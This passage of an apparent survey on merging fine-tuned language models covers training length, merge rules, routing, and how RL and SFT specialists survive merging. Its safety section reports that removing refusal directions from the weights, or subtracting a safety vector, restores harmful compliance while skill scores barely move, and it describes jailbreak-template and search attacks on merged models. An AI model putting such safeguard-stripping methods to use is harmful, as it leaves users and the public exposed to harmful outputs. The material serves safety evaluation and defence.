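With full fine-tuning, the specialists averaged 88.4% on their own tasks after 256 steps and 90.0% after 2,048, but the extra training made them worse for merging with every rule except plain averaging. The effect was similar in T5-base, where specialists improved from 78.2% at 256 steps to 82.4% at 1,024, while merges by task arithmetic and TIES lost about three points. LoRA specialists were more sensitive to long training, though a higher rank reduced the damage.

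Horoi and colleagues think that late training mostly teaches the specialists to memorise difficult examples. During most of training, the hardest tenth of the examples accounted for over half of the loss. Merging tended to erase what the specialists had learned from hard examples. More than half of the examples that the specialists got right and the merged model got wrong were among the hardest 30%. But removing the hardest examples from training made the merges worse, so the specialists must have learned something useful from them. The memorisation explanation also fits the gradient argument that early weight changes resemble mixed training more closely than later ones do.

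Stopping each specialist early is one way to choose the training length. Horoi and colleagues checked validation accuracy every five steps, halved the learning rate when accuracy stopped improving, and ended the run once the rate was very low. For LoRA, this matched or slightly beat the best single length for all tasks, with task arithmetic reaching 68.0%. For full fine-tuning, it didn't quite match the best length, but it beat 2,048 steps for every merging rule except plain averaging.

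#### A different result in newer language models

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, repeated the test on Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights. They trained LoRA specialists on 10,000 examples in each of the five MergeBench domains. For each specialist, they found the training step with the lowest validation loss and saved eight checkpoints between a quarter of that number of steps and five times it.

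Plain averaging again worked best with short training. In the largest model, averaging specialists trained for a quarter of the usual length gave a score of 64.8% on school mathematics problems, while averaging those trained for five times the usual length gave 20.3%, far below the base model's 61.6%. With TIES, by contrast, the score rose from 60.3% with the shortest training to 66.7% at three times the usual length. Kozodoi and colleagues argue that long training adds many small or conflicting changes, which TIES removes but averaging keeps.

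They recommend training specialists for two to five times as long as usual when using TIES, either alone or after DARE. The results for the 4-billion-weight model don't support this very well.

| Average over four domains (%) | Usual length | Best length for each domain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 48.1 | 54.7 |
| TIES | 51.1 | 59.8 |
| DARE, then TIES | 51.5 | 55.1 |
| Greedy soup | 56.3 | 61.1 |
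| Task arithmetic | 58.2 | 62.3 |

Task arithmetic did better than TIES in both columns, and in mathematics it reached 74.1% with the shortest training. Longer training may therefore help TIES without making it the best choice. Kozodoi and colleagues searched over three scales for task arithmetic but describe no such search for TIES, which may account for some of the difference. The right-hand column is also optimistic because it takes the best training length separately for each domain, while a developer who needs one model has to use the same merge for mathematics and coding.

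The two studies disagree most clearly about TIES with LoRA. Horoi and colleagues found that long training lowered its accuracy on image tasks by 16 points, while in the Qwen models long training improved TIES. Kozodoi and colleagues point to their larger models and higher LoRA rank to explain the difference. A higher rank might explain a smaller drop in accuracy, but it doesn't obviously explain an improvement. They also kept the learning rate constant, whereas the specialist image models were trained with a decaying one. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time in the same model, so the safest general conclusion is that the best training length depends on the merge rule and the training setup.

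#### Choosing specialists for the merge

Both studies found that the specialist with the best score on its own task may not be the best one to merge. A developer who plans to merge should therefore save checkpoints throughout training and choose among them by testing merged models. Five specialists with eight checkpoints each give 32,768 possible combinations, so in practice the developer has to limit the search, for instance to specialists at the same stage of training. Choosing among checkpoints is harder with downloaded models, because their owners usually publish only the final one. Horoi and colleagues recommend publishing intermediate checkpoints as well.

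Training length also complicates comparisons with mixed SFT. In the code-model experiment, every specialist and every mixed model trained for two passes through its data. A different length might have improved the merges, the mixed models, or both, and the experiment provides no way to tell which would have gained more.

Models can instead be merged several times during training, which the gradient theory also supports. *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough* (2026) compares five rounds of training and merging with a single merge at the end, keeping the total number of updates equal. The drawback of repeated merging is that separate teams would have to train in step.

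### Ensembling and routing

If merging loses part of what the specialists learned, a developer could keep them separate and combine them when the model runs, either in an ensemble or by routing. Routing weights the specialists according to the input and can give nearly all the weight to one.

Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts*, compared these methods on Phi-2, a language model with 2.8 billion weights. They used a public library of 256 LoRA specialists, each trained on a different language task. The main comparison used ten specialists from the same library, each trained on a group of similar tasks, and measured average loss on all 256 tasks. The inputs came without task labels.

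From best to worst, the main results were:

1. choosing the right specialist for every input, with the task known in advance
2. routing with learned weights
3. an ensemble with learned weights
4. an ensemble with equal weights
5. a merge with learned weights
6. a merge with equal weights
7. one LoRA model trained on all 256 tasks.

Both merges thus did worse than every ensemble. When Lotfi and colleagues interpolated between pairs of specialists, the combined loss on the two tasks didn't rise along the way, but picking the right specialist for each input still did better. This is consistent with the theory that linear connectivity isn't enough to preserve separate skills. Learning separate mixing proportions for each layer worked worse than learning one set for the whole network.

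The single mixed model came last, but each of the ten specialists had also trained on pooled data from many tasks. The experiment therefore compares a model trained on one mixture of everything with a merge of ten models trained on smaller mixtures. It suggests that grouping similar tasks can help when there are hundreds of them, but it doesn't show that separate training beats mixed training.

The better methods have drawbacks that a merge avoids. Lotfi and colleagues trained another model to imitate their best ensemble, so that they wouldn't have to run ten specialists for every token. This model did slightly better than an equal-weight ensemble but required a second stage of training. Learned routing takes less compute to run than an ensemble, but it has to keep all the specialists in memory, and the router can have more trainable weights than the LoRA specialists.

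Learning the routing or ensemble weights also required examples from all 256 tasks. A developer who has those examples could use them for mixed training. Horoi and colleagues combined routing with mixed training on the eight image tasks. They put their LoRA specialists into a routed model, then trained the router and specialists together on all the data for 4,000 steps. Accuracy reached 87.3%, compared with 68.0% for their best LoRA merge. Even with this joint training, starting from specialists that had trained too long gave a lower final accuracy of 85.1%.

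### Choosing a route when all the data can be pooled

For a developer who has all the data and wants one ordinary model, mixed SFT is the better default. It clearly beat merging on the smallest code models and was generally ahead within the five MergeBench domains, with a similar amount of training. At 7 billion weights, the difference in the code-model experiment was too small to show which method was better. There is no good evidence at this scale that merging reliably does better on the tasks in the training data.

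Mixing by default is less convincing when the datasets are very uneven in size. MergeBench had 591,000 SFT examples for mathematics and fewer than 6,000 for multilingual understanding. Shuffling them together would leave the smaller skill with about 1% of the examples from those two domains. A developer can show the rare examples more often, but has to find a suitable proportion and avoid memorisation. He et al. count low-resource languages and fine-grained safety training among the cases where merging clearly helps, because good mixtures are hard to build.

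Merging is also worth trying when the specialists already exist, since testing a few merges then takes much less compute than a new training run. Task arithmetic is a sensible rule to start with because it did reasonably well in MergeBench, was the most reliable rule on public checkpoints, and had the highest average score in the largest Qwen 3.5 model. Plain averaging takes even less compute because it has nothing to tune, but it can fail badly when the specialists have trained for a long time.

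If general knowledge matters as much as the new skills, the developer should test it separately and compare the merge with a mixed model that has been moved partway back to its base checkpoint. Both methods should also get a similar number of attempts, such as four merge rules against four mixtures or training lengths. If neither result is good enough and the developer has the extra memory, routing is likely to preserve more of the specialists' skills than another merge rule.

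## Merging to correct or restore safety behaviour

The specialist models compared so far mostly added skills. A developer may also want to merge a correction, such as one that stops toxic replies or restores refusals weakened by fine-tuning. The arithmetic is the same, but the failures a correction should prevent can be rare and serious, so a drop in performance that would be acceptable in coding may not be here.

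### Subtracting an unwanted behaviour

If adding a task vector gives a model a behaviour, subtracting it might remove the behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 Large, an early language model. They fine-tuned it on online comments with toxicity scores above 0.8 out of 1, then subtracted a scaled copy of the task vector from the original weights:

corrected = base − λ τ_toxic

They checked 1,000 outputs with an automatic toxicity classifier. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token.

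| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to raise its loss on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10 billion |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8% | 16.4 |

Subtraction cut GPT-2's toxic outputs to a sixth of their original number and hardly affected fluency. The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the change mattered. Subtraction also reduced toxicity more than fine-tuning on non-toxic comments did, but the difference was only about 8 toxic outputs against 18. GPT-2 continues text and has not been trained to refuse requests, so the experiment doesn't show whether subtraction would make a chat model refuse harmful ones.

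Subtraction can also remove refusals. Song and Zheng warn that subtracting a safety task vector from a safe model can recover an unsafe one. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared the chat model Qwen2.5 7B with a public copy modified to remove its refusals, and used the difference to estimate which directions in the weights control refusing. Removing only the strongest of these directions in each layer raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen answered from 20% to 64%. Its score fell only from 80% to 79% on school mathematics and from 74% to 73% on general knowledge, so a developer who checked only these skills would have missed the change.

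Ma, Shi and colleagues also used the same refusal directions in a repair called SubSafe-Merge, which deletes the part of an unsafe specialist's task vector that lies in those directions before merging. Merging an uncensored specialist into Qwen at a scale of 0.6 raised harmful answers to 46%, and the repair reduced them to 18% with no loss in mathematics. This result is less impressive than it looks because about 99% of that specialist's change, measured by squared size, lay in the deleted directions. The repair therefore removed nearly the whole specialist and left a model close to the original Qwen.

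A second uncensored model was a better test, because its maker had removed the refusals by SFT and preference tuning. Only 0.1% of its weight change lay in the refusal directions, and the repair lowered harmful answers only from 47% to 45%. A model can evidently lose its refusals through weight changes that a vector taken from one unsafe model doesn't capture.

### Merging a safe model with a less safe one

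Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data are harmless. One remedy is to average the fine-tuned model with the aligned model it came from, meaning the version that already refuses harmful requests:

restored = (1 − λ) aligned + λ fine-tuned = aligned + λ τ

Here τ is the fine-tuning task vector, so the remedy is task arithmetic with a single specialist and a scale below 1. It partly undoes every change from fine-tuning, so it is useful only if refusals return faster than the new skill disappears as the scale decreases.

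The same formula describes merging an unsafe specialist into a safe model, so whether the merge counts as restoration or damage depends on which model the developer started with. The results of Ma, Shi and colleagues for their first uncensored specialist can therefore be read either way. With the specialist's full change applied, Qwen answered about 61% of harmful requests. Moving 40% of the way back to the aligned model reduced this to 46%, and moving 80% of the way back reduced it to 26%, still above the original 20%. On Llama 3.1 8B, moving 40% of the way back reduced harmful answers from about 54% to 31%, compared with 17% for the original. Refusals returned roughly in proportion on Qwen and faster on Llama. However, the uncensored specialist had no new skill to lose, so these figures don't measure how much skill is lost when merging restores safety.

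In *LED-Merging*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) merged the chat version of Llama 3 8B with a model specialised in mathematics that answered harmful requests about twice as often as the chat version did.

| Llama 3 8B | Harmful requests answered (%) | School mathematics (%) | Competition mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 21.5 | 81.1 | 24.6 |
| Mathematics specialist | 42.0 | 79.0 | 36.7 |
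| Task arithmetic | 26.5 | 54.6 | 16.8 |
| TIES | 35.8 | 55.4 | 17.5 |
| Model Stock | 36.0 | 59.7 | 16.6 |
| LED-Merging | 21.0 | 49.9 | 16.1 |

Every merge restored some of the specialist's refusals but was worse at mathematics than both parent models. The developer would have done better to keep the chat model than to merge.

LED-Merging, proposed by Ma, Liu and colleagues, tries to protect the weights that matter for safety. It uses example data and gradients to estimate which weights matter for each task. It keeps a specialist's change only where the weight matters both before and after fine-tuning, and drops changes selected for more than one specialist. On Mistral 7B, the merged model answered 16% of harmful requests, compared with 54.8% for the chat model and 46.0% for the mathematics specialist. But it scored 50.3% on school mathematics, compared with 50.2% for the chat model and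 75.4% for the specialist, so it kept almost none of the specialist's advantage. Task arithmetic kept 42% of that advantage but answered 55.8% of the harmful requests.

The merge rule mattered much more in some of these experiments than in others. When Ma, Liu and colleagues merged the Llama chat model with a coding specialist that answered 61% of harmful requests, the share answered by the merged model ranged from 15% with LED-Merging and 17% with Model Stock to 45% with TIES. In the experiments of Ma, Shi and colleagues, four rules gave results within 3.5 points of each other. The difference is probably due to the base model. Ma, Shi and colleagues added one specialist to an already aligned model, so the safety training was part of the starting weights. Ma, Liu and colleagues started from the pretrained model, which made the safety training one of the task vectors, and a merge rule could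 trim it or let the other specialist override it. A developer who has the choice should probably use the aligned model as the base checkpoint.

The coding scores from the same experiment are hard to interpret. The chat model solved only 1% of one set of basic programming problems, whereas *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports 59% for the same model on a stricter version of that set. The 1% score is probably due to the format of the model's answers, so part of the apparent gain from merging may just be better formatting.

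Safety also depends on which checkpoint the model is merged back towards. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), which merges chat models with their pretrained versions to make their confidence more accurate, reports that this made them less safe. Scores on a test of toxic text fell towards the level of the pretrained model, while knowledge about hazardous subjects hardly changed. The paper argues that such a merge is always at least as safe as the pretrained model. That may hold for the two model families it tested, but the arithmetic of merging doesn't guarantee it. On Mistral, three standard merge rules produced models that answered 56% to 64% of harmful requests, more than either parent.

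### Merging against mixing for safety

In another paper titled *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) compared merging with mixed fine-tuning in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Arabic and Russian. Starting from Aya 23, a multilingual model with 8 billion weights and no special safety training, they trained one specialist only on safety examples, another only on general requests, and a mixed model on both, with about 15% safety data. They ran the comparison once with SFT and once with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

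In the table, "less harm" is the percentage reduction in answers that GPT-4 judged harmful, compared with Aya 23, and "wins" is the share of general requests on which GPT-4 preferred the new model's answer to Aya 23's. SLERP averages two sets of weights along an arc between them instead of a straight line.

| | SFT: less harm | SFT: wins | DPO: less harm | DPO: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, 15% safety data | 56.6 | 67.4 | 54.7 | 71.0 |
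| Safety data only | 64.4 | 64.8 | 68.2 | 75.0 |
| Weighted average | 49.1 | 76.0 | 48.6 | 75.0 |
| SLERP | 58.2 | 72.6 | 57.8 | 78.0 |
| TIES | 45.2 | 74.9 | 65.1 | 63.6 |
| DARE, then TIES | 56.1 | 70.0 | 55.9 | 78.5 |

The abstract reports gains from merging of up to 10% in safety and 8% in general performance, but no single model achieved both. TIES with DPO produced the safety gain but lost 7.4 points in general performance, while a weighted average after SFT produced the general gain but lost 7.5 points in safety. Only SLERP beat the mixed model on both measures under both kinds of training, with safety advantages of 1.6 and 3.1 points. After SFT, the four merges were on average less safe than the mixed model.

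The mixed model was also a weak baseline. With DPO, training on safety data alone beat the 15% mixture on both measures, so a mixture with more safety data might well have matched the merges. Aakanksha and colleagues searched over merge weights but tried no other proportion of safety data between 0% and 100%. Some merges beat this one mixture, but that isn't enough to show that merging is better for safety.

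Dividing the training data by language gave a more consistent result. Each of six specialists trained on safety and general data in one language, and a TIES merge of all six beat the multilingual mixed model by up to 6.6 points in safety and 3.8 in general performance. This is an easier case for merging because every specialist had learned to avoid harmful answers, so the merge didn't have to preserve that change from just one of them. Another option is to train the correction after the merge. Merging the SFT models first and then applying DPO reduced harm by 61.2%, compared with 57.8% for merging models already trained with DPO, but the win rate was four points lower.

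In a larger study of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, Yang and colleagues compared 13 merge rules with three ways of mixing preference data. Their own rule, RESM, which adapts TSV-M, gained an average of 15.0% on Llama 3 8B, against 10.2% for the best mixture. On Mistral 7B the gains were 3.4% and 1.5%. But on each model only four of the 13 rules beat the best mixture, and only TSV-M and RESM did so on both.

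The harmlessness score in this comparison averages a safety score and a score for answering harmless questions that look dangerous. On Llama, RESM raised the average from 59.1 to 79.6. All of that gain came from answering more harmless questions, where the score rose from 27.0 to 69.3. The safety score fell from 91.2 to 89.9, while the best mixture raised it to 92.1. DELLA combined with TIES had a lower safety score still, at 88.0. If that score is the share of safe replies, unsafe replies rose by more than a third while the harmlessness average rose by 34%.

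### Why a correction is harder to keep than a skill

A correction may change the weights only slightly, so a larger change can easily overwhelm it. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two specialists from Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model. One learned to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale. The other learned to refuse harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. They merged the two with equal weighting, using four different merging rules.

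The merged models kept between 88% and 95% of the refusal specialist's gain in refusing, but at most 16% of the grading specialist's gain in grading. The grading specialist alone scored 77.0% on grading, the best merge 12.9%, and the two TIES variants below 1%. The two task vectors were almost orthogonal, so conflicting directions don't explain the loss. The refusal vector was four to five times as large as the grading vector in every layer, and the refusal specialist had trained on about 29 times as many examples.

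When Choudhary and colleagues cut the refusal data to the same size, three of the four merging rules still scored no more than 10.5% on grading. DARE with TIES reached 20.0%, but its refusal rate fell to 29.2%, about the same as the base model's. Unequal size is therefore probably only part of the explanation. The base model scored 0.3% on grading, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the specialist apparently first had to learn to answer with a grade. Half of its change may not have been enough for that, and nobody tried a larger weight.

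Corrections are also harder to measure than skills, because the inputs that trigger the failure are rare. If one request in 10,000 would trigger the old failure, a random sample of 1,000 ordinary requests will usually contain none. Even on a purpose-built test set, zero failures in 300 independent prompts is compatible with a failure rate of about 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

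Averages can hide safety losses in individual languages, just as they hid the loss in harmlessness. After SFT, the SLERP merge by Aakanksha and colleagues was safer than the mixed model on average, but less safe in English, Arabic, Spanish and Russian. Large improvements in Hindi and French offset these losses.

Retained gain can be just as misleading for a correction. Suppose a base checkpoint answers 20% of harmful requests, the corrected specialist 2%, and the merged model 4%. The merged model keeps 89% of the gain, which would be a good result for coding, but it answers twice as many harmful requests as the specialist. For corrections, a developer should compare the failure rates directly.

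The problem is worse for agents because they may have many chances to take a forbidden action during a task. A small risk at each step adds up, whereas a refusal rate measures only one decision. Some harmful actions also can't be undone. An agent can often fix a coding mistake on the next turn, but it can't take back private data it has already sent. The safety experiments described here tested merged models' replies to requests rather than their tool use, so they leave this risk largely untested.

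### What to measure before and after a merge

A low rate of harmful answers to a fixed list of prompts can be misleading even for chat models. Ma, Shi and colleagues added a harmless mathematics specialist to several chat models, then tested the results with fixed prompts and two attacks. One attack searches for text that makes the particular model comply, and the other tries six public jailbreak templates and counts the best result. Merged Qwen answered 10% of the fixed prompts, 28% under the search attack and at least 66% with the templates. Merged Llama answered 6%, 12% and at least 22% on the same tests. Gemma 2 9B looked safest on the fixed prompts, at 2%, but answered 60% with the templates.

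The merge didn't necessarily cause this weakness. Under the search attack, unmerged Qwen answered 48% of requests, compared with 28% for merged Qwen, and unmerged Gemma answered 64% with the templates. A developer who doesn't test the base checkpoint could easily blame the merge for a weakness that was already there. The search attack used only 50 requests per model, so the 28% for merged Qwen has an interval from 17% to 42%.

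A safety test can also reward the wrong behaviour. Three of the four safety tests in MergeBench, by He and colleagues, count refusals, so a model that refused everything would get full marks on them. Automatic judges also make mistakes. Ma, Shi and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if two judges agreed, and this rule matched their own labels in 84 of 100 sampled cases. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes merged models that have drifted from the safety specialist's behaviour but whose replies stay below a toxicity threshold, so reading some of the replies is also worthwhile.

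Before merging, a developer should:

1. Test the base checkpoint and every specialist on the same safety prompts, including the specialists that have nothing to do with safety. Ma, Shi and colleagues found this more sensitive than their check of the weights.
2. Compare the sizes of the task vectors layer by layer, and try a larger weight for the correction if its vector is much smaller than the others.
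3. Record how often each model fails on the exact problem that the correction is supposed to fix, with enough prompts to detect a small change.

After merging, the developer should repeat those tests with the same system prompt and sampling settings, and add the following:

1. Rewordings of the original failure, in every language the model will serve, with the worst result reported alongside the average.
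2. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, scored separately from safety.
3. Ordinary skill tests, since a model too damaged to give a useful answer can look safe.
4. Attacks that adapt to the model, run on the base checkpoint as well.
5. For an agent, complete tasks in a sandbox with opportunities to take forbidden actions, counting the share of tasks in which it takes at least one.

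## Whether reinforcement-learned changes merge better than supervised ones

Almost every specialist in the comparisons so far learned from fixed examples or fixed preference pairs. Developers now often teach mathematics, coding and tool use with RL, so it matters whether changes learned that way persist after merging. Ren, Lu and colleagues (ICLR 2026) report in *Enough is as good as a feast* that RL specialists lose much less than SFT specialists when merged, but Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) report the opposite in *Sparsity Curse*.

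### Specialists trained for the comparison

Ren and colleagues trained their own specialists from Llama 3.1 8B on five tasks with answers that a program can check: mathematics, code, instruction following, logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, and document ranking. For each task, they trained one specialist by SFT and another by RL, then merged pairs of specialists trained by the same method. Each merged score in the table is a task's average score across its pairings with the other tasks.

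| Score (%) | Mathematics | Code | Instructions | Puzzles | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT specialist | 61.9 | 60.5 | 63.9 | 86.2 | 52.8 |
| SFT, plain average | 52.0 | 56.0 | 49.2 | 30.8 | 51.6 |
| SFT, TIES | 56.8 | 58.0 | 47.5 | 35.8 | 51.3 |
| RL specialist | 64.6 | 65.6 | 90.0 | 85.2 | 55.7 |
| RL, plain average | 62.1 | 61.7 | 84.4 | 37.8 | 54.4 |
| RL, TIES | 63.3 | 64.3 | 90.0 | 64.6 | 53.1 |

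With TIES, the paper reports an average loss of 7.1% for RL and 19% for SFT. The SFT figure should be 23%, because the paper puts the SFT specialists' average at 61.5 when their five scores average 65.1. Much of the loss in both groups comes from the puzzles. Without them, RL lost 1.9% and SFT 10.7%. On the puzzles alone, RL lost 24% with TIES. With plain averaging, it lost 56%, not far from SFT's 64%.

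The pattern held when Ren and colleagues changed the RL algorithm or the base model. On mathematics, code and instruction following, models trained with three RL algorithms lost 2.0% to 3.4% when merged with TIES, while SFT models lost 13.0%. On Llama 3.2 3B, RL lost 5.3% and SFT 17.6%. On Mistral Small 24B, RL lost nothing and SFT about 9% (the paper gives 4.3%, which again doesn't match its own scores). As they merged more specialists, up to five, performance fell gradually for RL and steeply for SFT.

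#### How much of the gain survived

All these losses are shares of the total score, and the paper gives no scores for the base checkpoints, so retained gain can't be calculated. The missing scores matter more than usual here because the RL specialists started with extra training. Before RL, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on mathematics, code and instruction data so that it would earn some rewards to learn from. Every RL specialist inherited whatever the model learned then, and merging them with one another wouldn't remove it.

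The SFT specialists' scores can serve as a rough substitute for the missing base scores. If the shared checkpoint scored 61.9% on mathematics, as the SFT specialist did, RL added 2.7 points and the TIES merge kept 1.4 of them. The merge would then have lost 2% of the RL specialist's total score but kept only 52% of the gain from RL. By the same estimate, TIES would have kept 75% of the gain on code and 100% on instruction following. Plain averaging would have kept 7% on mathematics, 24% on code and 79% on instruction following. The real checkpoint may have scored higher or lower, so these figures only illustrate how much the share of the total score kept can differ from the share of the gain kept.

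The puzzles are a cleaner test because the shared SFT stage contained none. When a merged model scores below the specialist, dividing its score by the specialist's gives an upper limit on the share of the gain it retained, because subtracting a positive base score from both would lower the ratio. With TIES, this limit is 76% for RL and 42% for SFT, which is probably the best evidence in the paper that RL changes survive merging better. The shared stage also contained no ranking, but the ranking results are mixed. RL lost more than SFT with TIES, less with task arithmetic and with DARE followed by TIES, and the same with plain averaging.

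The head start also complicates the comparison between SFT and RL. The SFT specialists apparently started from the pretrained Llama, while the RL specialists started from a checkpoint that could already follow instructions. MergeBench, by He and colleagues, found that instruction-tuned checkpoints merge better even when nearly all the specialist training is SFT. Some of RL's advantage could therefore come from the starting checkpoint. Training an SFT specialist from the same checkpoint as the RL specialists would have separated the effect of the checkpoint from that of the training method.

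### Why RL might cause less interference

Ren and colleagues propose three causes: training on the model's own outputs, updates that shrink as the model improves, and learning from failed attempts as well as successful ones.

#### The model's own outputs

A model needs smaller weight changes to learn from text it might have written itself. To test this, Ren and colleagues added rejection fine-tuning, which is SFT on the model's own attempts with the bad ones discarded, and then measured the length of each task vector.

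| Length of task vector | Mathematics | Code | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on outside examples | 6.50 | 7.75 | 4.83 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 2.36 | 2.17 | 1.70 |
| RL | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

Using the model's own outputs cut the length to about a third, and RL cut it to about a third of that. Part of the second reduction may come from the learning rate, which was 0.000001 for RL and 0.000005 for SFT. The paper gives no merge results for the rejection-tuned specialists, so we can't tell whether training on the model's own outputs is enough to make merging easier.

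#### The shrinking advantage

RL multiplies the gradient from each attempt by its advantage, which is the attempt's reward minus the average reward for that prompt:

A = r − E[r]

The average size of the advantage can't exceed the standard deviation of the reward:

E|A| ≤ √Var(r)

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model succeeds with probability p, then E|A| is 2p(1 − p). This is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time, 0.18 at 90% and about 0.02 at 99%. As the model masters a prompt, nearly every attempt gets the same reward, so there is little left to learn from it. SFT has no such factor, so Ren and colleagues argue that it keeps updating the model after it has learned enough.

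GRPO, the algorithm used in most of their experiments, also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the reward. This makes the average size of the advantage 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 1 when p is 50%, 0.6 at 90% and 0.2 at 99%. The average still goes to zero as p approaches 100%, but more slowly than it would without the division.

The proof assumes that the average reward approaches its maximum, but real runs usually stop well before that. This may not matter much in practice, because the advantage is also zero on prompts where the model always fails. The contrast with SFT is less well supported, because SFT gradients also shrink as the model gives the example answers higher probability, even without an advantage term. Adam's rescaling can also offset a gradual reduction in the gradients. The RL task vectors grew much more slowly during training than the SFT ones, which fits the argument,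 but a lower learning rate would also slow their growth.

#### Failed attempts

Ren and colleagues tested the third cause by merging models. They trained RL specialists with the advantage of every failed attempt set to zero, so that the models learned only from successes. These specialists were worse on their own tasks, scoring 58.5% on mathematics against 64.6% for ordinary RL. They also lost about 5% to 6% on each of three tasks when merged with TIES, while ordinary RL specialists trained for the same number of steps lost nothing. This is good evidence that learning from failed attempts helps, but the paper's explanation, that failed attempts lead to a less biased set of weight changes, is only a hypothesis.

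#### Task-directed and random changes

A merge could hurt a specialist simply by disturbing its weights, or because the other specialist's changes conflict with its own. To separate these possibilities, Ren and colleagues started from one specialist, θ₁, and moved its weights in two directions:

θ₁ + α(θ_merged − θ₁) + βz

The random vector z has the same length as the difference between the merged model and the specialist. Raising β hardly affected either kind of specialist. Raising α made the SFT specialists clearly worse but left the RL specialists about as good as before. The direction of the change therefore matters for SFT, which agrees with the experiment by Ilharco and colleagues in which a random vector left GPT-2's toxicity unchanged.

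The test is less informative about why RL specialists were unaffected. The RL changes may conflict less than the SFT changes, or they may just be ten times smaller. The random vector matches the merge in length, but the RL merge moved each specialist much less than the SFT merge did. If the mathematics and code vectors are roughly orthogonal, averaging them moves the SFT mathematics specialist by about 5.1 and the RL one by about 0.5.

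The same problem affects the paper's conflict norm, which is calculated by multiplying the two specialists' changes at each weight, squaring the negative products, adding them up and taking the square root. Making both task vectors ten times shorter makes this number a hundred times smaller, even if the same weights conflict. The share of weights with opposite signs doesn't depend on length, and it was also lower for RL, especially among the largest changes.

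A specialist that learns a skill with a smaller change is easier to merge, and a developer may not care whether RL itself or a low learning rate kept the change small. But if the learning rate is responsible, SFT with a low learning rate could have the same benefit.

### Merging released models

Wu and colleagues downloaded RLVR models released by different groups and merged those that shared a base checkpoint. They trained no models themselves. The table gives scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, for three pairs of RL models and one SFT pair, all based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

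| MATH score (%) | MATH-RL and Oat-Zero | MATH-RL and GPG | Oat-Zero and GPG | SFT pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two specialists | 72.5, 80.1 | 72.5, 77.6 | 80.1, 77.6 | 71.5, 45.5 |
| Their average score | 76.3 | 75.1 | 78.8 | 58.5 |
| Plain average | 63.0 | 63.3 | 60.8 | 71.9 |
| Task arithmetic | 54.3 | 66.0 | 46.7 | 71.3 |
| TIES | 55.0 | 62.9 | 57.3 | 71.1 |
| DARE | 63.4 | 62.7 | 60.8 | 72.3 |
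| SAR-Merging | 70.8 | 68.5 | 68.6 | not tested |

The standard rules left the RL merges 9 to 32 points below the specialists' average. Every RL merge also scored below the base checkpoint, which had no RL and scored 71.5%. Retained gain was therefore negative throughout, and merging had damaged ability that the base checkpoint already had. The same was true of the standard rules on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

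On MATH, merging the SFT pair recovered what one specialist had lost but added almost nothing beyond that. The merged models scored 71.1% to 72.3%, about the same as both the base checkpoint and the better specialist. They beat the average of the two specialists by about 13 points, but that average was low because the weaker specialist had fallen to 45.5%, far below the base checkpoint.

On GSM8K, the SFT merges seem to have achieved more, scoring 90.9% to 95.5% against about 86% for each specialist. One of those specialists, Aryabhata 1.0, scored 86.8% in this test, but *Aryabhata* (Rastogi, Dharashivkar and Varma, 2025) reports 94.8% for the same model on GSM8K. The merge may therefore have changed how answers were formatted or scored, revealing an ability that Aryabhata already had.

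Aryabhata is also a poor example of an SFT model. Rastogi and colleagues averaged three existing models, then trained the result with SFT and finally with RLVR. The only SFT pair at this size therefore includes a model whose last training stage was RL, and the pair merged without trouble.

#### The smaller models

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1.5-billion-weight models, all based on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The standard rules again left the RL merges 5 to 17 points below the specialists' average on MATH. This time the SFT merges also fell short, by 4 to 14 points. The paper gives the base checkpoint's score, 33.92%, so we can calculate how much of the two specialists' average gain each merge retained.

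| Retained gain on MATH (%) | DeepScaleR and RLinf | DeepScaleR and E1 | RLinf and E1 | SFT pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 51 | 56 | 46 | 76 |
| Task arithmetic | 63 | 67 | 57 | 5 |
| TIES | 54 | 79 | 50 | 54 |
| DARE | 55 | 73 | 52 | 53 |
| SAR-Merging | 94 | 106 | 82 | not tested |

By this measure, the RL pairs did no worse than the SFT pair, keeping an average of 59% of the gain across the four standard rules, against 47% for SFT. The RL specialists lost more points mainly because they had gained more. Results on GSM8K were less favourable to RL. Plain averaging left all three RL pairs slightly below the base checkpoint but raised the SFT pair above its average.

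But the base score is hard to believe. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists the developer's figure for this model as 83.9% on the 500-problem subset of MATH. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) independently measured 84.9% in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. Using a subset can hardly explain why these scores differ from the base score by 50 points.

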